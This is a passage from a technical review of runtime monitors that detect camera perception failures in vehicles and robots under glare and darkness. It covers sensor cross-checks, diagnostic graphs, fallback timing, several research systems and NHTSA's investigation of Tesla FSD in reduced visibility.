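The rule can remove a false detection, but it can't find a person whom the network misses, because there is no box to check. A crate that the network mistakes for a person would probably pass, because the blob program doesn't recognise people. If the lidar fails to produce a suitable blob for a real person, the system discards a correct detection, which is the more dangerous error at a landing site. Marking the box as doubtful would be safer than discarding it. Requiring a box for every blob would reveal some missed people, but it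 would also raise an alarm for every crate.

### Two object lists on a model car

The function monitor in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) instead raises an alarm without identifying which sensor is at fault. It checks whether perception is behaving correctly by requiring two sensors to consistently detect the objects in the area that matters for safety. The monitor calculates this area from values including the car's speed, steering angle and dimensions, and ignores objects outside it.

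Each list gives an object's class, distance, width and height, with a timestamp and a confidence score. Two objects match if the differences between their attributes stay below limits that the developers derive from a hazard analysis. Because the sensors run at different rates, the monitor waits a set time for an object's match. The published algorithm raises an alarm only if this time runs out without a match. A longer wait allows for a slower sensor but also delays the alarm.

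The researchers tested the monitor on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car in three scenes. The monitor raised no alarm for a wooden dummy outside the safety area. It raised an alarm when the dummy was inside the area and only one of the sensors detected it. It raised no alarm for a traffic light that both sensors detected. All three results were as intended, but three staged scenes can't be used to estimate error rates on a road.

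The two sources were also not fully independent. Both used the same type of object detector, and the distances in both lists appear to have come from the lidar. If so, a lidar error would have shifted both distances together, and the monitor would have missed it. The algorithm also treats two empty lists as consistent, so it raises no alarm if both detectors miss a pedestrian.

### Diagnostic graphs

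With three sensors, the pattern of agreement can indicate which one is wrong. Antonante and colleagues represent this pattern as a diagnostic graph. One set of nodes contains the possible faults, such as "the camera missed an object", and the other contains the tests and any prior knowledge about the faults. A line connects each test to every fault that could affect its result. The simplest algorithm searches for the smallest set of faults that explains all the failed tests.

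The table shows how this works when an object is present and a camera, a lidar and a radar check one another.

| Sensors that miss the object | Camera–lidar test | Camera–radar test | Lidar–radar test | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Fail | Fail | Pass | Camera is wrong |
| Camera and lidar | Pass | Fail | Fail | Radar is wrong |
| All three | Pass | Pass | Pass | No fault |

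Only the first explanation is correct. In the second case, the monitor rightly raises an alarm but blames the radar, the only sensor that detected the object. A fallback that ignored the radar from then on would make the situation worse.

Antonante and colleagues call a graph κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify every fault correctly, provided there are no more than κ of them. For N possible faults and tests that each compare two of them, one of the conditions is

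κ ≤ (N − 1)/2

With two sensors and one possible fault each, κ is at most 0.5, which rounds down to zero because faults are counted in whole numbers. With enough tests between the sensors, κ can be one for three sensors and two for five. The formula assumes that a test always fails when exactly one of its two sources is wrong, but may pass when both are. If a test can also miss a single fault, there is no guarantee. For the driving system in their experiments, the researchers calculate κ as 5 with perfect tests, 3 if a test can miss a fault shared by all its sources, and 0 if it can miss any fault.

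Real tests make mistakes, so the researchers also developed a probabilistic version, called a factor graph. It learns from labelled examples how often each test misses a fault or raises a false alarm, then looks for the most probable combination of faults. They tested it in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The simulated car had a camera, a lidar and a radar, and 18 tests compared the sensors' object lists with one another and with the combined list. Ten scenarios, including an overturned truck and a pedestrian hidden by a parked vehicle, covered different times of day and weather.

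The table compares four ways of interpreting the tests. Identification accuracy is the share of the 16 possible faults that a method classified correctly as present or absent. Detection accuracy concerns only whether there was any fault.

| Method | Identification accuracy | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Blame the sensor ranked as less reliable | 92.4% | 89.1% |
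| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Blame every source in a failed test | 84.9% | 89.1% |

The factor graph identified faults best, but its lead over a fixed ranking of the sensors was only 0.9 points. Its overall accuracy is also high despite many misses, because correctly reporting an absent fault counts as a success. The paper gives its recall, the share of real faults it found, as 67 per cent and its precision as 85 per cent. The factor graph did worst at detection because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. A developer who only needs to know when to slow down could therefore use the simpler rule that any failed test raises an alarm. The training and test samples came from the same ten scenarios, so all these figures may be lower on unfamiliar roads.

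In a separate scenario, a deer crossed the road, and the radar detected it while the camera did not. The monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, and the car needed about 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The camera and the lidar both missed it, so their lists agreed and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. In ten repetitions, in weather and light ranging from sunshine to night, the alarm came 7.54 seconds before the collision on average, with no false alarms. The paper doesn't report separate results for each type of light.

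A monitor that stored earlier detections of the deer could have bridged the gap, since an animal that leaves the radar's view is probably still nearby. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group, argued that consistency over time can help identify faults. In the later experiments, linking two successive moments raised the factor graph's identification accuracy only from 93.3 to 93.6 per cent.

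### What a visible and a near-infrared camera share

The same four steps apply to a visible and a near-infrared (NIR) camera. If the cameras are side by side, an object's position shifts between the two images by Fb/d pixels, where F is the focal length in pixels, b is the distance between the cameras and d is the distance to the object. With F = 1,000 and cameras 0.2 metres apart, the shift is 20 pixels at 10 metres and 4 pixels at 50 metres, so the monitor has to allow for distance when it matches objects. The prism camera built by Kim and Baek removes this shift, but a smear on its single lens affects both images.

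Visible and NIR cameras both normally have silicon sensors behind glass optics, and direct sun can cause saturation and glare in both. Their networks may also share training data, particularly if the developer converted labelled visible images into artificial NIR ones. Any unusual object missing from the visible images is then missing from the converted ones too.

The visible and near-infrared cameras have different filters and record different wavelengths, and plants and many dyes show different contrast in each. If the near-infrared camera has its own lamp, the two cameras also rely on different light sources at night. The table gives the results expected from these properties.

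| Situation | Visible camera | NIR camera with a lamp | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on a dark road, beyond the headlamps but within the NIR lamp's range | Probably misses | Probably detects | Conflict |
| NIR lamp fails, pedestrian in the headlamp beam | Probably detects | May miss | Conflict |
| Pedestrian in front of a low sun | May miss | May miss | Possible agreement on a wrong answer |
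| Mud on a window in front of both cameras | May miss | May miss | Possible agreement on a wrong answer |
| Lit LED brake lamp | Detects | May record it as unlit | Conflict without a fault |

Comparing visible and NIR images is therefore a promising way to catch perception errors caused by darkness, but a poor way to catch those caused by glare. Lidar would add a different kind of measurement, although sunlight can affect it too, as the road tests with simulated false returns showed. Radar uses radio waves, so glare should hardly affect it.

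### When one cause blinds both cameras

Suppose the visible camera misses a pedestrian in 2 per cent of the frames that contain one, and the NIR camera in 3 per cent. If these misses are independent, both cameras miss the pedestrian in 0.06 per cent of those frames (0.02 × 0.03). A shared cause can make joint misses more frequent than this.

Now suppose that glare blinds both cameras in 0.5 per cent of the frames, and that the two miss rates already include these cases. If a and b are the miss rates and c is the share of frames with blinding glare, the probability that both cameras miss the pedestrian is

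c + (a − c)(b − c)/(1 − c)

The second term covers frames without blinding glare, in which the misses are still independent. It comes to 0.015 × 0.025 / 0.995, or about 0.04 per cent. Adding the 0.5 per cent gives 0.54 per cent, nine times what the rate would be if all misses were independent. Neither camera's miss rate has changed, so separate tests of the two cameras would not reveal the difference.

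The effect on the monitor depends on how the planner uses the cameras. If the planner relies on the visible camera alone, the NIR camera detects the pedestrian in 73 per cent of the visible camera's misses, compared with 97 per cent if the two cameras' misses were independent. If the planner instead accepts any pedestrian that either camera reports, the only remaining misses are those that both cameras share, and comparing the cameras reveals none of them.

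Better networks that halved the misses not caused by glare would reduce the rate at which both cameras miss a pedestrian only from 0.54 to 0.51 per cent. Adding a radar that independently misses 5 per cent of pedestrians would reduce the rate at which all three sensors miss to about 0.03 per cent. This assumes that glare doesn't affect the radar and that the planner acts on a radar detection even when both cameras miss the pedestrian.

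A developer can measure the rate of joint misses by recording both cameras at once and labelling the pedestrians. In this example, the expected number of joint misses in 10,000 independent frames with a pedestrian is about 54, but it would be only six if the cameras failed independently. A modest test could detect this difference if it covers many separate drives and includes low sun as often as it occurs in real driving.

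The monitor can also check both images for glare. If large areas of both are saturated, two empty object lists are weak evidence that the road is empty, so the monitor can return "unknown" for those areas instead of counting the lists as agreement.

### Checks against other vehicles and roadside sensors

A camera in another position may not be facing the sun. In *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues propose that vehicles and roadside sensors use standard radio messages to send one another the objects they detect. Pedestrians and cyclists with connected devices could also send their positions. A monitor would combine this information into a common model of the surroundings and compare each vehicle's object list with it. If a roadside camera and two other cars reported a pedestrian whom one vehicle had missed, the monitor would signal that vehicle to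 switch to its fallback.

The researchers plan to test this design in simulation, and they acknowledge its difficulties. Messages arrive late and at irregular intervals. If a car is approaching at 20 metres a second and its reported position is 0.2 seconds old, the error is four metres, which would fail the 2.5-metre position test used for Apollo. The monitor can predict where the car is now, but the prediction may be wrong. It can also reject late messages, but one of them might contain the only report of a pedestrian.

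A monitor in a roadside computer would be independent of the vehicle's hardware, but it would receive only what the vehicle transmits. The standard messages include confidence values for an object's existence, its class and measurements such as distance. These values have the same weaknesses as other networks' confidence scores. Several cars of the same model may also run the same network and miss the same unusual object, so treating their reports as independent would repeat the mistake of ignoring common causes of failure.

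### Objects visible in only one band

A visible and a NIR camera can disagree even when both are working correctly, as with LED brake lamps, lettering on red signs and pedestrians lit only by the NIR lamp. A monitor that treats these differences as faults will raise alarms constantly on an ordinary evening drive.

One remedy is to compare only what both cameras should be able to detect. The developer measures, for each class of object, distance and type of light, how often each camera's network detects it. The monitor then raises an alarm only when three conditions hold:

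- one network reports an object with a confidence of at least 0.7;
- the other network normally detects at least 95 per cent of such objects under these conditions;
- the other network has not reported it for three frames in a row.

The numbers are illustrative. By day, a pedestrian 30 metres away might meet the second condition in both bands, so a detection in only one band would cause an alarm. At night and 80 metres away, the visible network might detect only 20 per cent of pedestrians, so a missed detection would be weak evidence that it had failed. The planner should still receive the NIR detection as a possible pedestrian, because the exemption concerns only whether the visible network has failed.

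Monitors also work better when they compare properties that both bands record. The two cameras should give the same position for a car even if its brake lamps look different in each, so the monitor can compare the positions and rely on the visible network alone for the state of the lamps. Detecting an error in the lamp state then requires another kind of monitor.

Every exemption creates a gap in what the monitor can detect. If the developer exempts pedestrians beyond 60 metres at night, the monitor can no longer detect that the visible network has also stopped recognising well-lit pedestrians at that distance. The exemptions also depend on the monitor classifying the light correctly. If it classifies dusk as day, it applies too strict a standard to the visible camera and raises false alarms, and if it classifies dusk as night, it may ignore a real failure. Paired, labelled recordings at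 dusk would show how often each network detects an object that the other misses, and the developer could use those counts to set the exemptions.

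## Turning an alarm into a safe response in time

A correct alarm prevents a collision only if the machine still has time to act on it. Once the light begins to degrade perception, the monitor has to raise the alarm, the system has to start a fallback or warn the driver, and the machine has to reach a safe state. For a car, a safe state might mean being stopped on the hard shoulder or driving slowly enough to stop within the distance its perception covers.

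### The time budget

A car that travels at 25 metres a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 52.1 metres to stop. If perception first detects an obstacle at 60 metres, the car has 7.9 metres to spare, which it covers in about 0.3 seconds. Everything that happens before the brakes take hold must fit into that time. For a detection distance D, speed v and deceleration a, the stopping-distance formula gives the available time as

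t = D/v − v/2a

The table applies this to several speeds, with a deceleration of 6 m/s² on a dry road and 3 m/s² on a slippery one. "None" means the car hits the obstacle even if it brakes at once.

| Speed | Detected at 60 m, dry | Detected at 40 m, dry | Detected at 60 m, slippery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 0.3 s | None | None |
| 20 m/s | 1.3 s | 0.3 s | None |
| 15 m/s | 2.8 s | 1.4 s | 1.5 s |
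| 10 m/s | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 4.3 s |

An ordinary monitor would exceed the 0.3-second limit. Suppose the network takes 0.07 seconds per image and the monitor waits for three alarms in a row, which adds 0.2 seconds at 10 frames a second. The brakes then need another 0.2 seconds to build up pressure. The total delay of 0.47 seconds leaves about 48 metres for braking, and the car hits the obstacle at 6.8 metres a second. If the car instead warns a driver as soon as the obstacle comes into range, and the driver takes one second to brake, the car hits it at 14.3 metres a second.

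A monitor gains far more time by reacting to the bad light itself. If low sun reaches the camera four seconds before the obstacle comes into range, the car is 160 metres from the obstacle. A monitor that detects the glare within half a second leaves 3.5 seconds, and the car needs 2.5 of those to slow gently to 20 m/s at 2 m/s². When the obstacle appears, the car then has 1.3 seconds to respond instead of 0.3. However, most glare hides no obstacle, so this monitor slows the car needlessly much more often than one that waits for two sensors to disagree about an object.

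The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), divides up the time in a similar way. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, it asks how long the company's driver-assistance system takes to recognise an obscured view, to decide whether to stay engaged and to alert the driver. It also asks how long after an alert the system switches itself off, and whether the car brakes or steers before then. The last two answers matter because a system that switches off soon after its alert, without braking first, leaves a surprised driver in charge of a car at full speed.

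### Slowing, stopping, switching sensor and handing over

Slowing down is usually the best first response to doubtful light, because it lengthens the time before impact and shortens the braking distance. It fails when the obstacle is already too close, as in the first row of the table. It is also inadequate when the network cannot detect an object, such as a pedestrian in a dark coat against the sun, at any useful distance. The car then hits the pedestrian at a lower but still dangerous speed.

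Needless slowing also has drawbacks, although the evidence on how serious they are is mixed. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Tesla vehicles, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). This suggests that a false alarm followed by moderate slowing is often tolerable, at least in a car whose driver can press the accelerator. It offers little evidence about hard braking in dense traffic.

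Stopping keeps the machine from driving into something, but it can still be hit. Suppose another car follows one second behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake equally hard, the second hits the first. If the first brakes at only 2 m/s², the second can brake harder and stop in time. The driver behind may be looking into the same low sun and react even later. Stopping is also a poor choice in a tunnel or on a railway crossing, and a drone in the air has to land instead. For the slow carrot robot, stopping is nearly always safe.

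Switching to another sensor lets the machine keep moving, and it can take effect within a frame or two if the second sensor and its network are already running. If they start only after the alarm, exposure and tracking need several frames to settle. The switch is unsafe if the cause of the alarm affects both sensors, as glare can with visible and near-infrared (NIR) cameras. It is also unsafe if nobody has tested the second network in the current light, because its faults in that light are unknown.

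Handing control to a person works when the person is attentive, can see better than the camera and has several seconds to understand the situation. But a driver may face the same glare, and long stretches of trouble-free automation make people less watchful. In October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car at a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with the driver-assistance system engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active, and nobody has established that poor visibility played a part. But if his account is true, a warning that relied on him to brake within a second or two would not have worked.

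These responses work better in combination. A car can begin to slow at the first alarm while warning the driver, then continue to a stop at a suitable place if the driver does not take over. This way, warning the driver does not delay the safe response, because the car is already slowing.

### Perception failures that matter to the plan

Many perception errors need no response. If a car fails to detect a parked van on a street it will not enter, its planned path remains safe, and braking would only create a hazard. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents a neural network, SPARQ, that distinguishes such errors from dangerous ones.

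SPARQ relies on another monitor to report that perception has missed a road user, with an estimate of that road user's position and velocity. SPARQ combines this report with a road map, the recent movements of the car and the other road users, and the car's planned path. It then rates the path as safe, risky or safety-critical.

The researchers created the training examples from the Las Vegas part of nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives. For each scene, they chose a position for a simulated perception failure. If a road user was near that position, they deleted it from the scene given to the planner. If not, they added one to the true scene only. The planner therefore always received a scene missing one road user, and a program then scored its paths in the complete scene. The program used seven rules written in signal temporal logic and ranked by importance, with avoiding collisions first,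 staying on the road second and keeping to the lane centre near the end. A path could therefore lose many more points for hitting a cyclist than for leaving its lane. Training used about 1.5 million of these altered scenes.

SPARQ finds a recovery by rating a batch of alternative paths at once. If it rates the current path as unsafe, the car takes one of the alternatives with a better rating. Rating about 256 paths takes 24 milliseconds, or 42 batches a second, and proposing a replacement takes another 6 milliseconds. A car at 25 metres a second travels 0.75 metres in those 30 milliseconds, which are a tenth of the 0.3 seconds in the earlier example. The rule-based program that produced the training labels takes about 50 milliseconds for the same task.

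Chakraborty and colleagues compared SPARQ with three methods that assume the worst about the missed road user. Two calculate every position the road user could reach within a time limit, at either constant or changing speed, and raise an alarm if the planned path crosses this region. The third treats the situation as a game in which the car and the missed road user both try to collide. The table shows the results for safety-critical paths.

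| Method | Critical paths caught | Alarms that were correct | Checks per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARQ | 92% | 72% | 42 |
| Reachable region, constant speed | 92% | 35% | 100 |
| Reachable region, changing speed | 99% | 30% | 100 |
| Two-player game | 94% | 23% | 100 |

For every 100 critical paths, SPARQ would catch 92 and raise about 36 false alarms. The most cautious of the three methods it was compared with would catch 99 and raise about 231. SPARQ misses more critical paths than two of these methods and runs more slowly than all three, which look up results calculated in advance, although Chakraborty and colleagues claim that it beats them on every measure. Its advantage is that it raises far fewer false alarms. Part of this advantage may come from the test, because the scoring program and SPARQ's training data used the same model of vehicle motion, while the other methods used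 a different one.

The paper illustrates recovery with two scenes. In the first, the car changed lanes to avoid a vehicle that perception had missed. In the second, a kerb and another vehicle left no safe path, so SPARQ chose a risky one that took the car off the road and past the obstacle. The worst-case method allowed only a complete stop in both scenes. The scenes illustrate how stopping can be needlessly drastic, but the paper reports no success rate for the recoveries and no test on a moving car.

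The researchers also did not simulate a change of light. They gave SPARQ the missed road user's actual state, whereas a monitor that detects glare can normally indicate only that part of the image is unreliable. One of the paper's illustrations suggests how SPARQ might be used without that state. It moves an imaginary missed road user around a map and colours each position by SPARQ's rating of the planned path. A car could run the same check on the area hidden by glare, and slow down only if a road user somewhere in that area would make its path critical. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and low sun often hides the road straight ahead, where almost any missed road user would matter.

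### Backing away and trying again

A slow robot can go back the way it came, which a car on a busy road cannot do. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) uses this option for robots whose neural network converts camera images directly into movement commands. Such a network has no separate list of objects to check, so the researchers retrained it to produce a sign of trouble along with each command.

The retrained network summarises each image as a set of normal distributions, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each learned feature. During training, a penalty keeps these close to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The same penalty then serves as a score for unfamiliar input:

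score = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), summed over all features

A feature with standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the score if its mean is 0, and 4.5 if its mean is 3. The robot raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, which Wang and colleagues set by conformal prediction on held-out drives. They cut these drives into segments that don't overlap and argue that this makes the segments exchangeable, as the method requires. This is doubtful, because segments from one drive share the same light and surroundings.

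After an alarm, a technique called Grad-CAM produces a heatmap showing which parts of the image raised the score most. The robot divides the heatmap into left, centre and right. If the trouble is on the right, it turns left, and vice versa. Otherwise, it replays its recent movements in reverse. If the alarm persists after a set number of attempts, it stops and asks a person for help.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a four-legged Spot robot with two navigation networks, and ran 20 trials for each type of failure. The table shows the results for the DECISION network, including a version that ignored the heatmap and chose recovery movements at random. "Handled" means the robot detected the failure and then recovered or, if recovery was impossible, asked for help.

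| Failure | Detected | Handled | Handled with random movements | Average time with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black camera images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.0 s |
| Dead end | 100% | 95% | 75% | 11.3 s |
| Blocked path with a way out | 100% | 75% | 55% | 7.3 s |
| Person or object suddenly close | 90% | 85% | 55% | 2.2 s |

The heatmap seems to help with obstacles. Each difference rests on only a few trials, such as 15 successes against 11 for the blocked path, but all three favour the heatmap. The robot also completed a 300-metre route from a cluttered indoor plaza through a park without human help, recovering from three failures on the way. The retraining did little harm to ordinary navigation, where the success rate stayed at 90 per cent in one task and fell from 90 to 80 per cent in another.

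Only the black images relate to light, and they are an extreme case. Random movements worked just as well in that case because the correct response was to give up and ask for help. The trial therefore shows that the robot detects a complete loss of its images, but not that it would detect gradual dusk or turn away from glare. Even for black images, the request for help took 5 seconds with DECISION and 10 with the other network, presumably because the robot first used up its attempts to recover. A walking robot may be able to safely take a few blind steps backwards over ground it has just crossed, but a car at 25 metres a second would travel 125 metres in those 5 seconds.

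### Learning where strong light causes trouble

Another approach is to have a robot remember what disturbed it and plan later paths to avoid it. In *Don't Fool Me Twice*, Ravie, Jong and colleagues (2026) built a wheeled robot that does this. One of its cameras measures depth by emitting infrared light, and strong light from other sources can overexpose the camera. The robot estimates its position from the camera's images and depth measurements, so overexposure can make it lose track of where it is.

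The robot continuously calculates how uncertain its position estimate is and compares the result with a threshold from an earlier, undisturbed drive. When the uncertainty exceeds the threshold, the robot saves its recent images and measurements. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, then receives a description of the disturbance and proposes a visible cause, such as a bright torch. The robot finds the object in its images, stores a numerical description of it and estimates how far its effect extends. The estimate at a position x is

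f(x) = A Σ exp(−½ Q(x − c)) + b, summed over the small cubes that make up the object

Here c is the centre of a cube, A is the strength of the disturbance and b is the background level. Q is the squared distance, scaled by how far the effect spreads horizontally and vertically. For a single cube with A = 2, b = 0.5 and a spread of one metre, the estimated disturbance is 1.7 at one metre and almost 0.5 at three metres. When the robot later recognises a similar object, it adds this estimate to the penalty for nearby paths and tends to keep its distance.

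Ravie and colleagues placed pocket torches in the robot's surroundings to test this. They show a map of the learned disturbance around a torch but give no measurements of how much the robot improved. The results they do measure are for problems other than light. When the real robot faced large plain sheets that offer the camera no features to follow, the average time with a poor position estimate fell from 8.3 to 3.7 seconds, but these averages cover successful runs only. In a simulation with gusts of air, a drone survived 81.8 per cent of trials with the method and 40.9 per cent with a planner that only avoided obstacles. The paper reports 25 trials, although these percentages fit 18 and 9 out of 22.

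The robot also needs some other protection at the first encounter. In the torch test, it used a laser scanner to avoid collisions. Protection at later encounters depends on identifying the cause correctly, and the best vision-language model in the researchers' comparison reached a precision of 85.7 per cent. Low sun would be harder to learn than a torch because it has no fixed position on a map. A robot would have to store the sun's direction and the time of day, much as the monitor for the taxiing aircraft learned to rate perception as less reliable on clear afternoons.

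### Tesla's system for detecting degraded visibility

The largest public case of late alarms involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates but requires a human driver to supervise it and take over when needed. NHTSA describes FSD as relying exclusively on cameras. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and it introduced software to detect when poor visibility was degrading the cameras' performance.

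NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024. The opening record, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of poor visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian and another involved a reported injury. At this stage, the agency was asking whether FSD's engineering controls reacted appropriately to poor visibility.

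On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. By then the agency had identified nine crashes and narrowed the alleged defect to a failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA (2026) states the test as whether an alert leaves the driver "with sufficient time to respond". Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* puts the number of vehicles at 3,203,754, up from about 2.4 million at the start.

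The main evidence is in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing record of the first stage. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not recognise the conditions, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before impact. NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers of additional crashes in similar surroundings, with late or absent alerts. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Just Auto, a trade publication, NHTSA was examining whether six more crashes were related.

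NHTSA has not concluded from these observations that the cars have a defect. It writes that the crash data "raise concerns" and still calls the defect "alleged". The records do not show that an earlier alert would have prevented any particular crash, which would depend on the driver, the speed and the distance. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would also require the distance driven, and NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage with and without FSD. The agency suspects that gaps in Tesla's labelling of crash data led to under-reporting.

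Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to the agency. Tesla's own analysis found that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. That is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them, and it implies that the update would have made no difference in the other six.

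NHTSA's investigation is only partly about light. Its documents group sun glare with fog and airborne dust, and the summaries do not break down the nine crashes by condition. A monitor that checks the image as a whole could catch fog but miss glare that affects only part of it. The July letter also excludes conditions that a car can overcome, such as ordinary darkness with headlamps on or a light source it can handle by changing exposure, so the investigation provides no evidence about normal night driving.

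Tesla's full position is not public. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire response, and Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers marked data on eight incidents. In public, Tesla says that FSD requires active supervision and does not make a car autonomous. But in its letter, NHTSA also quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether such statements imply more capability than the system has.

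Tesla said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced the method or which cars used it. If this means the network receives raw sensor values instead of processed images, the method could preserve detail that processing discards. It could not restore saturated pixels or remove light scattered inside the lens.

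In its letter of July 2026, NHTSA asks Tesla for much of what an outsider would need to judge the monitor, including counts of correct alarms, false alarms, missed failures and correct silences for two versions of the detection software, along with their thresholds. It also asks what Tesla did to reduce false alarms and needless braking, and whether this led to more missed failures. NHTSA also asks about Tesla's decision in 2024 to change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. False alarms annoy drivers less when the alert is quieter, but a driver who is not looking at the screen is more likely to miss a real one. The agency also requests all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", whose contents are not public.

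Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for the question about false alarms to 23 September, after the company said it needed more time to compile the supporting studies. In October, Digital Trends still described the case as an engineering analysis, with no recall. Tesla began to release version 15 of FSD in November. According to the company's notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), this version handles speed better in bad weather, but there are no published test results for that claim. The notes also list less strict monitoring of the driver's attention in the faster driving modes, where drivers have the least time to respond to a late warning.

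## Evidence on which sensor to choose

A monitor can compare a second sensor's output with the camera's, and the machine can switch to the second sensor after an alarm. The second sensor is worth adding only if it works in conditions where the visible camera fails. Researchers have tested this for several kinds of sensor, but many comparisons change the training or the network along with the sensor, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better sensor.

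### What a fair comparison needs

Both sensors should record the same scenes at the same moment, with the same field of view and a similar resolution. Each needs its own exposure setting. The labels should cover objects that appear in only one band. If people label only the visible images, a pedestrian found only by the near-infrared (NIR) network counts as a false detection.

The networks need comparable training too. Most start from weights learned on visible photographs, which favours the visible camera. The result can also depend on which network is used. In the tests by Stillger and colleagues, moving from colour to NIR lowered one network's score by almost 16 points and another's by about two.

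Using images from farm machinery in South Korea, Kang (2026) found in *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* that testing in familiar places can favour one sensor over another. Kang trained networks to segment the ground ahead from four inputs: colour, NIR, both together, and a greyscale version of the colour image. The greyscale version serves as a control because, like the NIR image, it is a single brightness map copied into three channels. Any advantage of NIR over it should therefore come from the band, not the format.

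The dataset's original split put separate recordings into the training and validation sets, but several recordings covered the same plots. With this split, near-infrared (NIR) appeared to beat colour at finding the edges of rice paddies. Kang then used GPS tracks to group the recordings into three sites, and tested each network on a site excluded from its training. NIR no longer beat colour consistently on any of the five ground classes that matter for driving. Combining the two did not consistently beat colour either, although the combined network had at least 1.8 times as many parameters. Two results at one site favoured adding NIR to colour, but both reversed when Kang held out a different site. The networks had partly learned to recognise particular fields, which had helped NIR more than colour.

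Kang calls the second camera "unproven" for this task, and the evidence supports little beyond that. Data from three sites cannot rule out a modest benefit, and all the images show clear daylight, when NIR probably adds least. The collection's makers intended the pair of cameras for dusk as well. Kang also points out that earlier reports of gains from NIR, including one on the RANUS street scenes from Seoul, came from tests that didn't keep locations separate.

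A comparison of sensors for a moving machine should also cover the full range of light the machine will work in, and include closed-loop runs. Offline error only moderately predicted failures in the road tests with the Volkswagen Passat, so the sensor with the lower offline error may not result in better driving.

### Visible and NIR images from the same robot

Kim and Baek come close to a fair comparison of the sensors themselves. Their robot carried two of the prism cameras described earlier, which gave it a stereo pair in each band. It also had an NIR lamp and a lidar to measure true distances. The cameras' clocks differed by less than a microsecond. The robot recorded outdoors by day and at night, and indoors in good light and in the dark. The researchers used 39 videos for training and four, totaling 7,000 frames, for testing.

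The tests used existing networks, trained on visible images, for stereo depth estimation and object detection. The table gives depth error as a root mean square and detection performance as mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections.

| Input | Depth error | Detection (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 8.943 m | 0.756 |
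| NIR | 9.646 m | 0.703 |
| Both, combined in the YCrCb colour format | 8.528 m | 0.571 |
| Both, combined with fixed weights | 7.692 m | 0.744 |
| Both, combined with learned weights | 7.567 m | 0.809 |
| Both, with a retrained depth network | 6.747 m | – |

Visible images beat NIR images on both tasks, and the best combinations beat both. The method with learned weights converts the colour image into hue, saturation and brightness, and changes only the brightness. If V is the visible brightness and N the NIR value, the new brightness is

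V′ = αV + βN

A small network sets the visible weight α and the near-infrared weight β separately for each pixel. As an illustration, suppose a nearby coat at night has V = 0.1 and N = 0.6, because the near-infrared lamp lights it, while a distant wall under a street lamp has V = 0.5 and N = 0.05. Equal weights of 0.5 would give 0.35 for the coat and 0.275 for the wall. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 for the coat, and 0.9 and 0.1 for the wall, give 0.5 and 0.455, so both stay visible. The result is an ordinary three-channel image, which an existing perception network can process without changes.

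Adding a second band can also make perception worse. The YCrCb method reduced the depth error slightly but lowered the detection score by almost a quarter. Fusion with fixed weights reduced the depth error by 14 per cent but made detection slightly worse. A developer would therefore have to test a fusion method on every task that uses the fused images.

The lowest depth error, 6.747 metres, came from a network that extracts features from both bands and matches the left and right views by alternating between fused and NIR features. Kim and Baek trained this network further on their own images, but the visible and NIR scores come from the network as others had trained it, so some of the 25 per cent improvement over visible images may be due to training. When they retrained the network to match only the fused features, the error was 7.440 metres, so how a network uses the second band matters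 a good deal.

The depth errors may be less serious for a robot than they look, because a root mean square gives large errors extra weight. If 99 points are exact and one is 90 metres out, the result is 9 metres. Most of the improvement could be in distant points that hardly affect a slow robot. The main scores also combine all the lighting conditions, so they don't show how much of the improvement came at night.

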